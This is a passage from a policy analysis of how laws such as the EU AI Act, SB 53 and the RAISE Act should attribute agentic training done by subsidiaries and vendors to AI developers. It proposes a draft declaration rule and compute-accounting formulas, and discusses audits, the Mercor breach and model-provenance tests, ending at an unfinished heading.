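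Another weakness is that whether training must be documented can depend on who releases the model. The vendor in the example used an eighth of the computing that went into the base model. When it returns the weights to the developer, the developer has to document that training, because the vendor did it on the developer's behalf. If the vendor instead licensed the same base model, trained it in the same way and released the result under its own name, it would be below the one-third threshold and wouldn't become the provider of a new model. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would then not require anyone to document the training.

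#### Contracts with suppliers

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that substantially modifies one of these systems can become its provider, whatever share of the computing the modification used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that this rule is harder to apply to general-purpose and agentic systems, because their intended purpose and level of risk are less obvious.

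Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools, services and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the law. A recital explicitly includes suppliers that train or retrain models. This flow-down clause gives the provider a legal reason to demand a vendor's training records.

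It doesn't cover a general-purpose model unless the model is part of a high-risk system, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A developer of general-purpose agents therefore has to describe its vendors' work, but no matching rule requires the vendors to help. A careful developer would require that help by contract anyway, but one that didn't might find that its vendor had deleted the logs.

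According to a Commission document described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far enforced the Act mainly through technical discussions with companies. The Commission expects these discussions to intensify after August 2026, and it reserves formal powers for companies that don't cooperate.

### The example under each law

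The U.S. Senate bill on AI risk evaluation, which isn't law, takes the widest approach. All three companies in the example could qualify as developers, so outsourcing the agentic training wouldn't exempt it from the bill.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the developer? | Whoever trained the model, or initiated its training, with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, but a group acting in concert can qualify | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system |
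| What do affiliates count for? | The revenue test only | The revenue test, with a separate duty to disclose owners | Nothing in the definition | A parent that owns the system is itself a developer |
| Does the subsidiary's training count? | Probably | Probably, with a stronger argument | Yes, as training on the provider's behalf | Yes |
| Does the vendor's training count? | Probably, but it is easier to dispute | Probably, with a stronger argument | Yes, as training on the provider's behalf | Yes |
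| Must the developer describe that training? | No | No, unless the regulator adds a rule | Yes, to the AI Office on request | Yes, on request |

The AI Act handles the example best because it puts the duties on the company whose name is on the model and counts work done on that company's behalf. Under the two state laws, counting the training done by the subsidiary and vendor would only help determine whether the model was covered. The public would learn nothing from this about how they trained it.

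### Should companies that modify other companies' models have duties of their own?

The EU's one-third test is a compromise in a longer debate about how to regulate downstream developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses that term for anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, by fine-tuning it or building tools around it. That includes Cursor and, read literally, a vendor that trains a customer's checkpoint and hands it back.

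They argue that such companies can undo the original developer's work. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, somebody else may be able to train the refusals away. A modifier can also increase the danger unintentionally, by improving a useful ability that also has harmful uses. For example, agentic training that teaches a model to find and fix software faults may also make it better at exploiting them. The original developer can't predict every change that others will make, so rules that apply only to it won't address all of the risk.

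The main argument against regulating modifiers is that there are so many of them. They range from individuals to large corporations across the world, and compliance costs burden the smallest most. They may also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it. Williams and colleagues therefore consider two alternatives. Governments could require the original developers to limit what others can do to their models, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

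When customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's own service, the developer can check the data and refuse the job. Moonshot could not do this for most users of Kimi K2.5 once anyone could download the weights. Duties on the original developer are therefore a much weaker substitute when the base model is open, and many companies that do their own agentic training start from open Chinese models.

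The objection about numbers is less persuasive for large-scale agentic training than for fine-tuning in general. A student can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, but reinforcement learning across thousands of software tasks requires environments, graders and a lot of computing power. Few companies can do this today, but that could change if Mercor's plan for ordinary companies succeeds, and a rule that is manageable for 20 developers might be unworkable for 2,000.

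Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would add targeted duties on modifiers only if modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This was reasonable in March 2025. The case for targeted duties is stronger now that Cursor has used more computing power to train a model than the company that built the base model did.

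Any such duties still have to work when each company knows only part of what happened. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands problem" and argue that the AI Act's reliance on disclosure by providers doesn't solve it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while one company remains primarily responsible. They focus mainly on businesses that use agents, such as banks, but the idea suits outsourced training quite well. In the example, the developer would be responsible for the whole declaration, and the vendor would have to describe its graders accurately, because it may be the only company that knows how they work.

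## What would a rule attributing outsourced training need to say?

No law in force sets out when one company's agentic training counts as another's. The draft rule below combines existing tests, mainly the ownership threshold in export controls, the control test in securities law, and the "on behalf of" wording in the nuclear protocol and the EU's AI Act.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the closest published proposal. It would count all the money and computing that a developer spends on a model through its "activities, purchases, and partnerships". It would also treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they can't split a model to stay below a threshold. But the proposal is about accounting, and it leaves open what counts as control and what a vendor has to disclose.

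The draft separates a developer's duty to describe any agentic training that went into its model from its duty to add up the computing to see whether the model passes a legal threshold. The duty to describe training can be broad, because an unnecessary entry only adds some paperwork, but the duty to add up computing has to be narrower, because the total may decide whether the law applies.

### Which acts count?

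> The declaration covers all agentic training that went into the model. This means updating its weights, generating trajectories to train it on, and building environments, tasks or graders to order for its training.

Of these acts, only updating the weights changes the model directly. A rule limited to weight updates would miss vendors that record trajectories for fine-tuning or write the graders.

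The draft also counts the computing used in failed attempts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. The same reasoning applies to whole training runs. If a developer sends one checkpoint to three vendors and keeps the best result, the draft counts the computing for all three runs, because the rejected runs helped the developer find the best one. The declaration need only describe the chosen run in detail.

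The words "went into the model" exclude the vendor's work for other customers. They also exclude work the developer helps fund, such as a university's training of agents on donated computing time, unless that work ends up in the developer's model.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if they justify this in writing. The draft also leaves out refusal training, because it isn't agentic training.

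### Whose acts count?

> Training counts as the declaring company's own if any of these did it:
>
> 1. the declaring company, or a company in which its ultimate parent holds at least half the shares, directly or through a chain of such holdings;
> 2. any other company under the same control;
> 3. anyone working with the declaring company's funding for that work, on its specific instructions or on its behalf;
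> 4. the seller of trajectories or a checkpoint, if the declaring company knew, or should have found out, that they came from agentic training.

The first test is included because anyone can apply it from a share register. Starting from the ultimate parent means it also covers sister companies. The second test stops a group from avoiding the rule by selling 51% of its training subsidiary to a friendly fund and otherwise operating as before.

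The third test covers independent vendors. It also covers work done before a change of ownership, such as Cursor's on Grok 4.6, if Cursor did that work on SpaceX's behalf.

A rule that attributed training to whoever controls the weights would work badly for a vendor that holds a developer's checkpoint for three months and trains it to order. The vendor controls the weights throughout but is doing the developer's work. The European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a customer modified a model, and that works when a customer fine-tunes a model through its developer's online service.

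The fourth test is the most ambitious. It is meant to cover vendors that train an agent with their own money and sell the results later, which the third test would miss.

### How far back does the rule go?

> The declaration goes back to the start of the model's original general training. If the company started from a model or dataset that anyone could freely obtain, it only has to name that model or dataset, unless the company's own group made it or had another company make it.

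The starting point comes from the European Commission's guidelines and also settles whether two companies' successive training runs on one model count together, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves open.

Casper and colleagues propose exempting free public resources because good records of their origins often don't exist, and because anyone can already use them, so they give the developer no special advantage. But a developer could publish a half-finished model, build on it the next day and leave the earlier work out of its count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer still count anything it released within, for example, six months before the new project began.

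The draft has no time limit, because a company should have records of its own work however old it is. This is a little unfair to a company that builds on its own two-year-old model, because it would have to describe how it made the model, while a competitor building on the same model could just name it.

Composer 2 is a borderline case. Anyone could download Kimi K2.5, but Cursor used it through a commercial partnership, and Casper and colleagues exempt only what a developer gets for free. The draft would require Cursor only to name Kimi, because Kimi was public and Moonshot hadn't made it for Cursor. Leaving out Moonshot's agentic training is a serious omission, but Cursor hasn't seen the records it would need to describe that training.

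### What must the company ask its suppliers?

> The company must report what it knows or could reasonably find out. Before buying trajectories or a checkpoint, it must ask the seller in writing which models were involved, how they learned the skill, and how many attempts the seller threw away.

This standard resembles one in American chemical regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical manufacturers to report what they make. If a company hires another to make a chemical and the hired company files the report, the customer must supply whatever the hired company doesn't know and can't reasonably find out, according to EPA's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Fact Sheet* (2024).

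How much a company can reasonably find out depends on its relationship with the other company. A parent can order its subsidiary to hand over training logs, so it has no excuse for not knowing. A buyer of ready-made trajectories can only ask, and should be able to rely on a written answer unless there are obvious signs that it is false. One sign would be a price far below the usual 10,000 yuan or so for a record of complex work, because a low price may mean the seller copied the record from another company's model.

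Strict liability, as in the suspended affiliates rule, would punish buyers for lies they could not have detected. A rule limited to what the buyer actually knew would be worse, because it would reward buyers for not asking.

### Flow-down clauses and the vendor's own duty

Every contract for commissioned work must require the vendor to keep its training records, supply the information required for the declaration, and put the same terms in its subcontracts. The vendor must also answer to the authority for its own part of the work.

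In the Beijing order for 100,000 questions, at least three layers of middlemen separated the developer from the students who wrote the answers. A record-keeping clause should bind each company in such a chain that runs a model or hires people to write tasks and graders. The students should not have to sign it, because those companies can keep the records of the individuals they pay.

Contracts already spread AI rules in this way. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that suppliers outside the EU may receive questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses from European customers even when it is unclear whether the Act applies to those suppliers. They add that a contract clause doesn't by itself make a supplier subject to the statute. If a vendor deletes its logs, the developer may be able to sue, but the regulator may have no case against the vendor. The draft therefore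 gives the vendor its own duty.

EPA offers a practical model. When one company makes a chemical to another's order, they can choose between two ways of reporting:

- The customer starts the report, naming the chemical, the quantity and its uses. The maker then receives an email and sends its manufacturing details directly to the agency. Neither company sees what the other submitted.
- The maker files the whole report, if the two have agreed this in writing.

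Both are liable if nobody reports. For AI training, the first method should be the default because the developer knows which model the work was for and the vendor knows how it was done. The vendor should only have to describe its own part, since, as Williams and colleagues note, it may know little about the original model.

The draft also follows the agency's approach to foreign suppliers. If an American company has a chemical made abroad, it will probably count as the importer and have to report. Similarly, a developer whose vendor is outside the authority's reach would be responsible for the whole declaration.

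### What is exempt?

> For ready-made environments, tasks and graders, the company need only name the product and its supplier. Rented machines and ordinary software need no separate entry.

A ready-made environment can safely have a short entry because the developer must still declare the training it does in that environment. Exempting ready-made checkpoints in the same way would leave an entire training run out of the declaration. The draft therefore doesn't exempt checkpoints or trajectories that a company buys, even standard ones.

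Under American rules on minerals from conflict zones, a company "contracts to manufacture" a product only if it has some actual influence over the manufacturing, according to a fact sheet from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Putting its brand on another company's generic product isn't enough. This test is sensible for training environments but would be a bad one for finished models, because a company could buy a complete agent, put its name on it and have nothing to declare.

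### Adding up the computing

The total attributed to the declaring company is

A = s₁C₁ + s₂C₂ + … + sₙCₙ,

where each C is the number of operations one entity used for training, and each s is the share of that computing attributed to the declaring company, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations, its subsidiary uses 6 × 10²⁴ and an independent vendor uses 3 × 10²⁴, all on the same model. An illustrative threshold is 10²⁵. None of the three reaches it alone, but if every share is 1, the total is

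(2 + 6 + 3) × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵,

which is over the threshold. The result depends heavily on how the law sets the shares.

| How the law sets the shares | Sum, in units of 10²⁴ | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs count in full | 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 | Yes |
| The subsidiary's run counts in proportion to a 60% stake | 2 + 3.6 + 3 = 8.6 | No |
| The vendor's run counts at a fixed 65% | 2 + 6 + 1.95 = 9.95 | No |
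| Half the vendor's computing trained another customer's model | 2 + 6 + 1.5 = 9.5 | No |

Only the last reduction makes sense. The 65% comes from an American tax credit. Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a company can generally count 65% of what it pays outsiders for research. A model learns as much from a vendor's computing as from its developer's, so there is no reason to apply that discount here, though it may suit a tax credit, which costs the government money. Nor does a model learn less when outsiders own 40% of the company that trained it. In the draft, the share is the fraction of the computing that went into the declared model.

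Each company must also report only what it added. If the three companies trained the model one after another and each reported the model's running total, the figures would be 2 × 10²⁴, 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵. Adding them would give 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost double the true amount of 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Estimates create a further problem near the threshold. The European Commission accepts figures that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. The developer above could honestly report 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, because the true total is only about 29% higher. A rule would be safer if it covered any model whose error range extends past the threshold.

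#### Models that teach other models

When a developer fine-tunes its model on another model's trajectories, a rule has to specify whether the computing used to train that other model counts toward the developer's total. The European Commission excludes it. Casper and colleagues would include it, citing DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct development costs below $6 million for V3, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

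Counting every teacher's training would make totals grow indefinitely, although they are right that such figures mislead. Suppose a developer trains three models in turn, using 6 × 10²⁴ operations for each, and each model teaches the next. The third would have a total of 1.8 × 10²⁵, even though no run was larger than the first. The draft therefore adds a teacher's training only if somebody trained the teacher to supply this model. Otherwise, the developer describes the teacher and adds only the computing used to generate the trajectories.

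That computing is usually small. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a vendor ran a model the size of GLM-4.5 on 100,000 attempts as long as those in *LIMI*, the total would be at most about

2 × (3.55 × 10¹¹) × 42,400 × 100,000 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations,

or less than a three-thousandth of the threshold. Environments add almost nothing at all. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 10,000 tasks would cost a developer between $2 million and $20 million without adding a single operation to the developer's total.

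Casper and colleagues' proposal for a cost threshold separate from the computing threshold is worth following, because data from human experts is expensive but needs almost no computing, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot. A developer that stayed under one threshold would therefore tend to exceed the other.

#### Should computing decide who has to declare?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that lawmakers can define training compute precisely enough to use it as a legal trigger. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, the law has to say whether the repeated part counts twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, the law has to say whether that compute counts too. An AI system may also discover a better design for its successor, which could then stay below the threshold because of compute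 that went into the earlier model. States might answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

They would instead regulate large developers, including "closely related groups of entities" where appropriate. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Outsourcing training would presumably not help a developer stay under that threshold, because payments to a training vendor are spending too.

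The proposed $1 billion spending test is better than the computing total for deciding which large companies must file declarations. It can't replace the rest of the rule, because a developer that has to file still needs to know whose training to describe. It would also miss smaller companies that build capable agents by training open models. A legislature could use the spending test for the largest developers and keep the computing total for everyone else.

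### The six arrangements under the draft

| Arrangement | Why it counts | What the company describes | Share of computing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A subsidiary or sister company trains the model | Same group | The whole run | 1 |
| 2. A cloud company runs hosted training | Work on the company's behalf | The whole run, including the part on rented machines | 1 |
| 3. A vendor supplies environments and graders | Work on the company's behalf, if made to order | The specification, tasks and graders if made to order, otherwise the product's name and supplier | 1 for any models the vendor ran to generate training data to order |
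| 4. A vendor sells trajectories | Knowing purchase, or work on the company's behalf | The model that produced them and how it learned the skill | 1 for generating them, and 1 for training the teacher if somebody trained it for this job |
| 5. A vendor trains a checkpoint and returns it | Work on the company's behalf | The whole run | 1 |
| 6. The company starts from another developer's base model | Knowing purchase, if the base isn't public | The name of a public base, or the training history of a private one | 0 for a public base, 1 for a private one |

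The draft handles subsidiaries, hosted training and returned checkpoints well, but is weaker on trajectories and base models. A buyer of trajectories depends on the seller's answers, and a company that starts from a public model can leave out any agentic training the model already had. The draft deliberately counts the computing behind public models as zero, because otherwise a student who fine-tuned a large open model for an afternoon might have to file a declaration. The European Commission does include the computing behind any existing weights that a provider builds into its model, but it also has the one-third test to keep small modifiers out.

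The draft also covers copying without a contract. A company that records trajectories from a competitor's model through ordinary customer accounts has generated them itself, so it must declare them and name the model.

### One environment, five developers

Environments that a vendor sells to several developers are the hardest case. Suppose a vendor builds a copy of an accounting program with 1,000 tasks and sells it to five developers for $1 million each. At the premium Barber and Denain report, one developer would pay $4 million to $5 million for exclusive use, so the vendor would earn about as much either way. Lawmakers have to decide whether building this environment was part of anyone's training.

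A rule could make exclusivity the test, as EPA does in chemical reporting. EPA counts a customer as a manufacturer alongside the company it hires only if that company makes the chemical exclusively for that customer. The customer must also specify the chemical and control the total amount and the basic technology. If the hired company makes the same chemical for a second customer during the reporting period, even in a different year, neither customer counts as a manufacturer and only the hired company reports.

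American tax law takes the opposite approach. Research is "on behalf of" a company if the company has a right to the results, even a non-exclusive one. But the agreement must predate the research and require the company to pay even if the research fails.

The table compares an exclusivity test with one that depends on whether the environment was made to order.

| How the environment came about | Exclusivity test | Made-to-order test |
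|---|---|---|
| The vendor built it on its own initiative and sold it to five developers | No developer has to describe it | Each developer names it |
| Developer A ordered it, and the vendor later sold it to four others | No developer has to describe it | A describes it and the others name it |
| All five agreed on the specification beforehand | No developer has to describe it | All five describe it |

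The second row is the best argument against the exclusivity test. Developer A chose the tasks and the graders, and its model learned from them. Under the test, A would no longer have to describe them if the vendor found another customer, perhaps a year later. Developers could also avoid the duty by giving up exclusive rights, which would make the environment cheaper.

A rule should therefore count outsourced training work as the developer's own when its design was made to order for the developer. Exclusivity is evidence of this, because a company that pays four or five times the ordinary price for it has probably had some say in what it is buying. If a vendor changes a ready-made environment for one customer, only the change is made to order. But if the vendor changes the grader, the customer should describe the whole grader, because a small edit can alter what the model learns to do.

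When five developers buy from the same vendor, the rule should count the full amount for each of them, not a fifth, because each model learns the same amount from an environment however many others train in it. If the vendor sold all five the same trained checkpoint, each would count the full run, and together they would count five times the computing the vendor used. That is fine for a threshold that applies to each model separately.

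Someone still has to describe the shared environment in detail, and the vendor is the obvious choice. It could file one description with the authority and receive a reference number, which all five developers would cite. If the environment's grader later turned out to reward cheating, the authority could look up which models had trained in that environment.

A startup that builds environments with its first customer's advice, as some reportedly do for Anthropic, could get around the made-to-order test by claiming that it built them on its own initiative. The law could presume that an environment was made to order if the vendor had only one likely customer when it started work, and let the companies show otherwise.

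The law should also ignore who bears the risk of failure. In one of the IRS's examples, a company reimburses $200 of a researcher's costs and pays another $100 only if the research succeeds. The $100 doesn't count as payment for research. If a declaration law copied this rule, a lab could avoid attribution by paying only for tasks it accepted.

### Objections

#### It would turn ordinary purchasing into a legal problem

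A developer buys thousands of things that slightly affect its models, and nobody wants a declaration that lists them all. The exemptions for ready-made environments, rented machines and ordinary software remove most of them. But leading labs have much of their material made to specification, so the exemptions would help them less than they would help a small company that buys ready-made products.

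The declaration should at least have one entry per contract rather than one per task. At the prices above, a quarterly contract for $300,000 to $500,000 buys between 150 and 2,500 tasks. A single entry with the specification and the graders would be manageable, but anything important would be hard to find among 2,500 entries.

#### It would expose trade secrets

Developers want to hide their training priorities, and vendors want to hide how they build environments. Okoro and Radeljić note that customers outside the EU may already be unable to get complete information from AI vendors because of intellectual-property restrictions, security concerns or weak contractual rights.

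Splitting the report solves most of this problem. The vendor can send its graders to the authority without showing the developer how it made them, and the developer can identify its model without telling the vendor anything new. Neither has to publish anything, but the authority would then hold a file on what every leading lab is training its models to do. That file would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, and good security would reduce the risk of a leak but not eliminate it.

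#### It would burden small vendors

Most environment startups have fewer than 20 employees. The EPA exempts small manufacturers from reporting, including those that, together with their parent company, have annual sales below $12 million. If a small company makes a chemical for a large one, only the large one is liable for the report.

A similar exemption would suit AI training because the developer would take on the paperwork and the training would still be declared. The law would need to measure a company's size by revenue, since headcount is misleading in this industry. Halluminate, for example, has nine people but revenue of perhaps $50 million a year, so it can afford to do the paperwork itself.

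#### Two companies might declare the same training

If SpaceX and Cursor both had to declare the training of a Grok model, the authority would receive two reports of the same run. For chemicals, eCFR's *Duplicative reporting* requires only one report per site for each chemical. The customer and the maker can agree on who files it, but both are liable if neither does. A training rule could treat SpaceX and Cursor the same way.

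Sometimes both companies should declare the same training run. If a vendor trains a developer's checkpoint and also releases its own version, two models are on the market, and the declaration for each needs to cover the run they share. The authority would have to avoid counting that run twice in any national total, which would be easy if each run had a reference number. A duplicate declaration is a much smaller problem than a run that neither company declares because each assumed the other had.

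## How could an authority check that outsourced training was declared?

The draft rule requires a developer and its vendor to report the same contract separately, so the cheapest check is to compare their reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar check on trade in dangerous chemicals, and most of the larger entries don't match.

### Matching the buyer's report with the seller's

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention declares every year how much of certain chemicals it exported to, and imported from, every other member. The secretariat of the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, compares the two sides' figures and records a discrepancy if they differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for "Schedule 3" chemicals such as hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in large amounts. The thresholds for the more sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals are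 lower.

OPCW (2025) counted 807 transfers above the thresholds in the declarations for 2023. Of these, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, which involved 89 countries. The rate was almost the same for 2019, at 581 of 817 (71%), according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

Many of the causes of discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists them for governments, and most probably have an equivalent in AI training.

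| Cause in the chemical trade | Likely equivalent in outsourced training |
|---|---|
| One state reports litres and the other kilograms, or reads "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half | One company counts tasks and the other counts environments |
| A state declares the wrong chemical | The vendor records a training environment and the developer records a test |
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | The vendor delivers in December and the developer first trains in March |
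| A state applies the threshold to each trader instead of the national total | The companies split one order into several small contracts |
| The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The vendor names a middleman or a subsidiary in Singapore |
| Both states check their records and find no error | Both companies stand by their reports |

In one of the guidance's examples, state A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a chemical to state B, which declares imports of only 20. A rechecks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap falls from 35 tonnes to 15, and the secretariat stops counting it as a discrepancy. According to OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), the secretariat found that the most common causes of the discrepancies for 2015 were differences in how states applied the treaty's decisions and collected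 their data.

An AI authority that treated every mismatch as a sign of cheating would therefore waste most of its time. But matching works much better for Schedule 1, the chemicals with the closest links to weapons. States declared 29 transfers of these for 2023, and both sides reported 28 of them. Such transfers are rare, and states report each one individually instead of adding up a year's trade.

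Contracts for agentic training are more like Schedule 1 in this respect, because a vendor may have only a few large customers. If the authority issued a reference number for each contract before delivery and both companies used it, most of the mundane causes in the table would disappear.

Matching can't find a contract that neither company reports, and a startup that depends on one customer might well agree to leave an order out. Matching also can't find work done entirely within the developer's own group, or trajectories that a company copied through ordinary customer accounts, because there is no seller to file the other report.

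### Following the money down the chain

An auditor can check the developer's reports against its contracts and invoices. A contract shows whether the developer wrote the specification, which decides whether an environment counts as made to order under the draft rule. Invoices and bank records show what the developer paid. If it paid a vendor $2 million and declared one contract for $400,000, it would have to explain the difference. Companies also find it harder to hide payments than to misdescribe work, because their accountants and the tax authorities need the same figures.

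The authority needs a right of access at every level of subcontracting. Without one, the audit stops at the first company that refuses, and the main contractor's invoices may not show who wrote the tasks or which model generated the trajectories. The authority may be unable to inspect a foreign subcontractor, whatever the contract says.

An auditor should ask for a vendor's complete list of projects, which is short, and sample only the detailed files. Suppose a vendor has 84 projects, four of which its customers failed to declare. An auditor who picks 20 at random and compares them with the declarations will find at least one of the four with probability

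1 − (64 × 63 × 62 × 61)/(84 × 83 × 82 × 81) ≈ 0.67.

Comparing the whole list would find all four. Any sample the auditor takes must be random, or vendors will take care only over the part they expect to be checked, as the contractors in the Beijing order did.

Even after a perfect audit of the vendor, the authority would need the developer's logs to find out whether a model was trained on the material.

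### The Mercor breach

The hacking of Mercor, a data vendor, suggests how much a vendor's records can contain. In late March 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

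Mercor's clients had included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed how several of them select data, instruct the people who label it and plan their training. Nobody has publicly established how much of this information the hackers got. Most of the data they claimed to have taken was source code, video interviews and identity documents.

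The most detailed description comes from *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous and unverified analysis of two small sample files. It describes 84 project workspaces, more than 60 of which had rubrics or other grading criteria, and a project to build reinforcement learning environments for consulting work. The database also recorded what each client paid for a contractor's time. If this is accurate, an inspector with lawful access to one company could partly check several leading developers' declarations in a few days.

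The same records are a tempting target for thieves. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the stolen data was on sale for an alleged $1 million, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such material. The paper stresses that it is unclear how much training data leaked. The files may also include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

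Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, according to Dina. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Even so, Dina reports that Mercor was in talks that month to double its valuation to $20 billion, so vendors may not lose enough from a leak to make them spend heavily on security.

Careless storage can do similar damage without any hackers. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*).

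An authority could hold only a list of contracts and a hash of each file, and inspect the files themselves at the vendor's office. Collecting every vendor's graders and tasks in one place would create a better target for hackers than Mercor. The authority could use the hashes to check whether a vendor had altered a file since delivery, but they would be useless to a competitor. This would limit what hackers could steal from the authority, but it would not protect the vendor's own copies, and a law requiring vendors to keep logs for years would give hackers more to steal.

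### What a cloud company can see

Developers often rent machines for training, and the owners of those machines have their own records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require computing providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify theirs. Heim and other researchers then suggested that providers also keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce the rules. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, providers in practice have to check who owns some of their customers, but the rule requires little information about what those customers run.

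The useful records for checking a training declaration are the customer's identity and ultimate parent, the number of chips, the dates, and the broad type of work. If a developer declared no training after June and its cloud provider logged six weeks of weight updates starting in August, the authority would have strong evidence of an omission. It would still have to find out whether the training was agentic.

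Agentic reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than ordinary training because much of the work consists of running the model to generate attempts at tasks. To the provider, this can look like a finished chatbot serving customers. Ansari notes that customer checks suit large, identifiable customers with long jobs, and are harder to apply when the provider is running models and receives huge numbers of small automated requests. Frequent changes to the model's weights would reveal training, because a finished model's weights stay the same for weeks. Fireworks AI, for example, had to load new weights throughout the training of Composer 2. A provider could log these changes without reading the customer's data, which would ease some of the privacy concerns Ansari raises.

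Cloud records won't help with a developer that owns its data centre or copies an open model on its own machines. Very short jobs, such as LIMI's fine-tuning, are also hard to find in these records.

In a more ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips could issue receipts for the chips' work, which might in principle show whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning. The paper says this fact alone may not be very useful. It would, however, be very useful for checking a developer's declaration that it had done no reinforcement learning.

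### Reports from staff and contractors

An authority will learn of some omissions only from people involved in the work. Each person usually knows one part of what happened: an expert on an hourly contract knows the tasks, a sales manager at the vendor knows the customer, and an engineer at the developer knows whether the material went into a model. The authority may need information from two or three of them to connect a training environment to a released model.

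Contractors notice things that regulators would want to know. In April 2026 a class action in northern California accused Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients, and of training clients' models on material that other companies might own, according to an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces in part. Mercor called the claims in the lawsuits against it speculative and strongly disputes them. If the second allegation were true, the material would be the kind of source a declaration should list, and invoices would be unlikely to reveal it.

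Vendors have contractors sign confidentiality agreements, so a law would have to let contractors report to the authority despite these agreements. It would also have to protect people who work for a subcontractor, as the early version of New York's RAISE Act did for some reports. Legal protection may not be enough if a vendor records its contractors' screens, because few people will write to a regulator from a monitored computer.

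A disgruntled contractor may exaggerate in a tip, and a lack of tips does not show that all training was declared, especially at a firm with nine employees. Tips are most useful for deciding which of a vendor's contracts to audit first.

### Testing the model

An authority can also examine the finished model for signs of its origins. Researchers have developed tests for whether one model descends from another, and separate tests for whether a model was trained on another's outputs.

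#### Does one model descend from another?

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker produced it by further training or compressing a base model. The tester usually has full access to the base model but can only send questions to the suspected derivative.

Some tests of this kind are quite accurate. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tried a method by Nikolic and colleagues that uses only the models' answers. The method identified 146 of 160 true descendants (91%) and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a new model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about 0.4 false alarms. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that looks for all of a model's relatives at once. When 50 candidates included two relatives, the method found both 96% of the time. It listed 2.1 models on average,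 so it seldom listed an unrelated model.

Low error rates matter because a false claim about a model's origins can cause serious legal and reputational harm, as *Stemma* (2026) points out. The paper's benchmark uses models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.5. The tests may work equally well on much larger models, but this benchmark can't show that.

A descent test could have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi if Cursor had kept denying it. The test is much less useful when a subsidiary or vendor trains the developer's own checkpoint. It would confirm that the new model descends from the developer's old one, which nobody disputes, but it would not show who did the training in between.

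#### Did it learn from another model's outputs?

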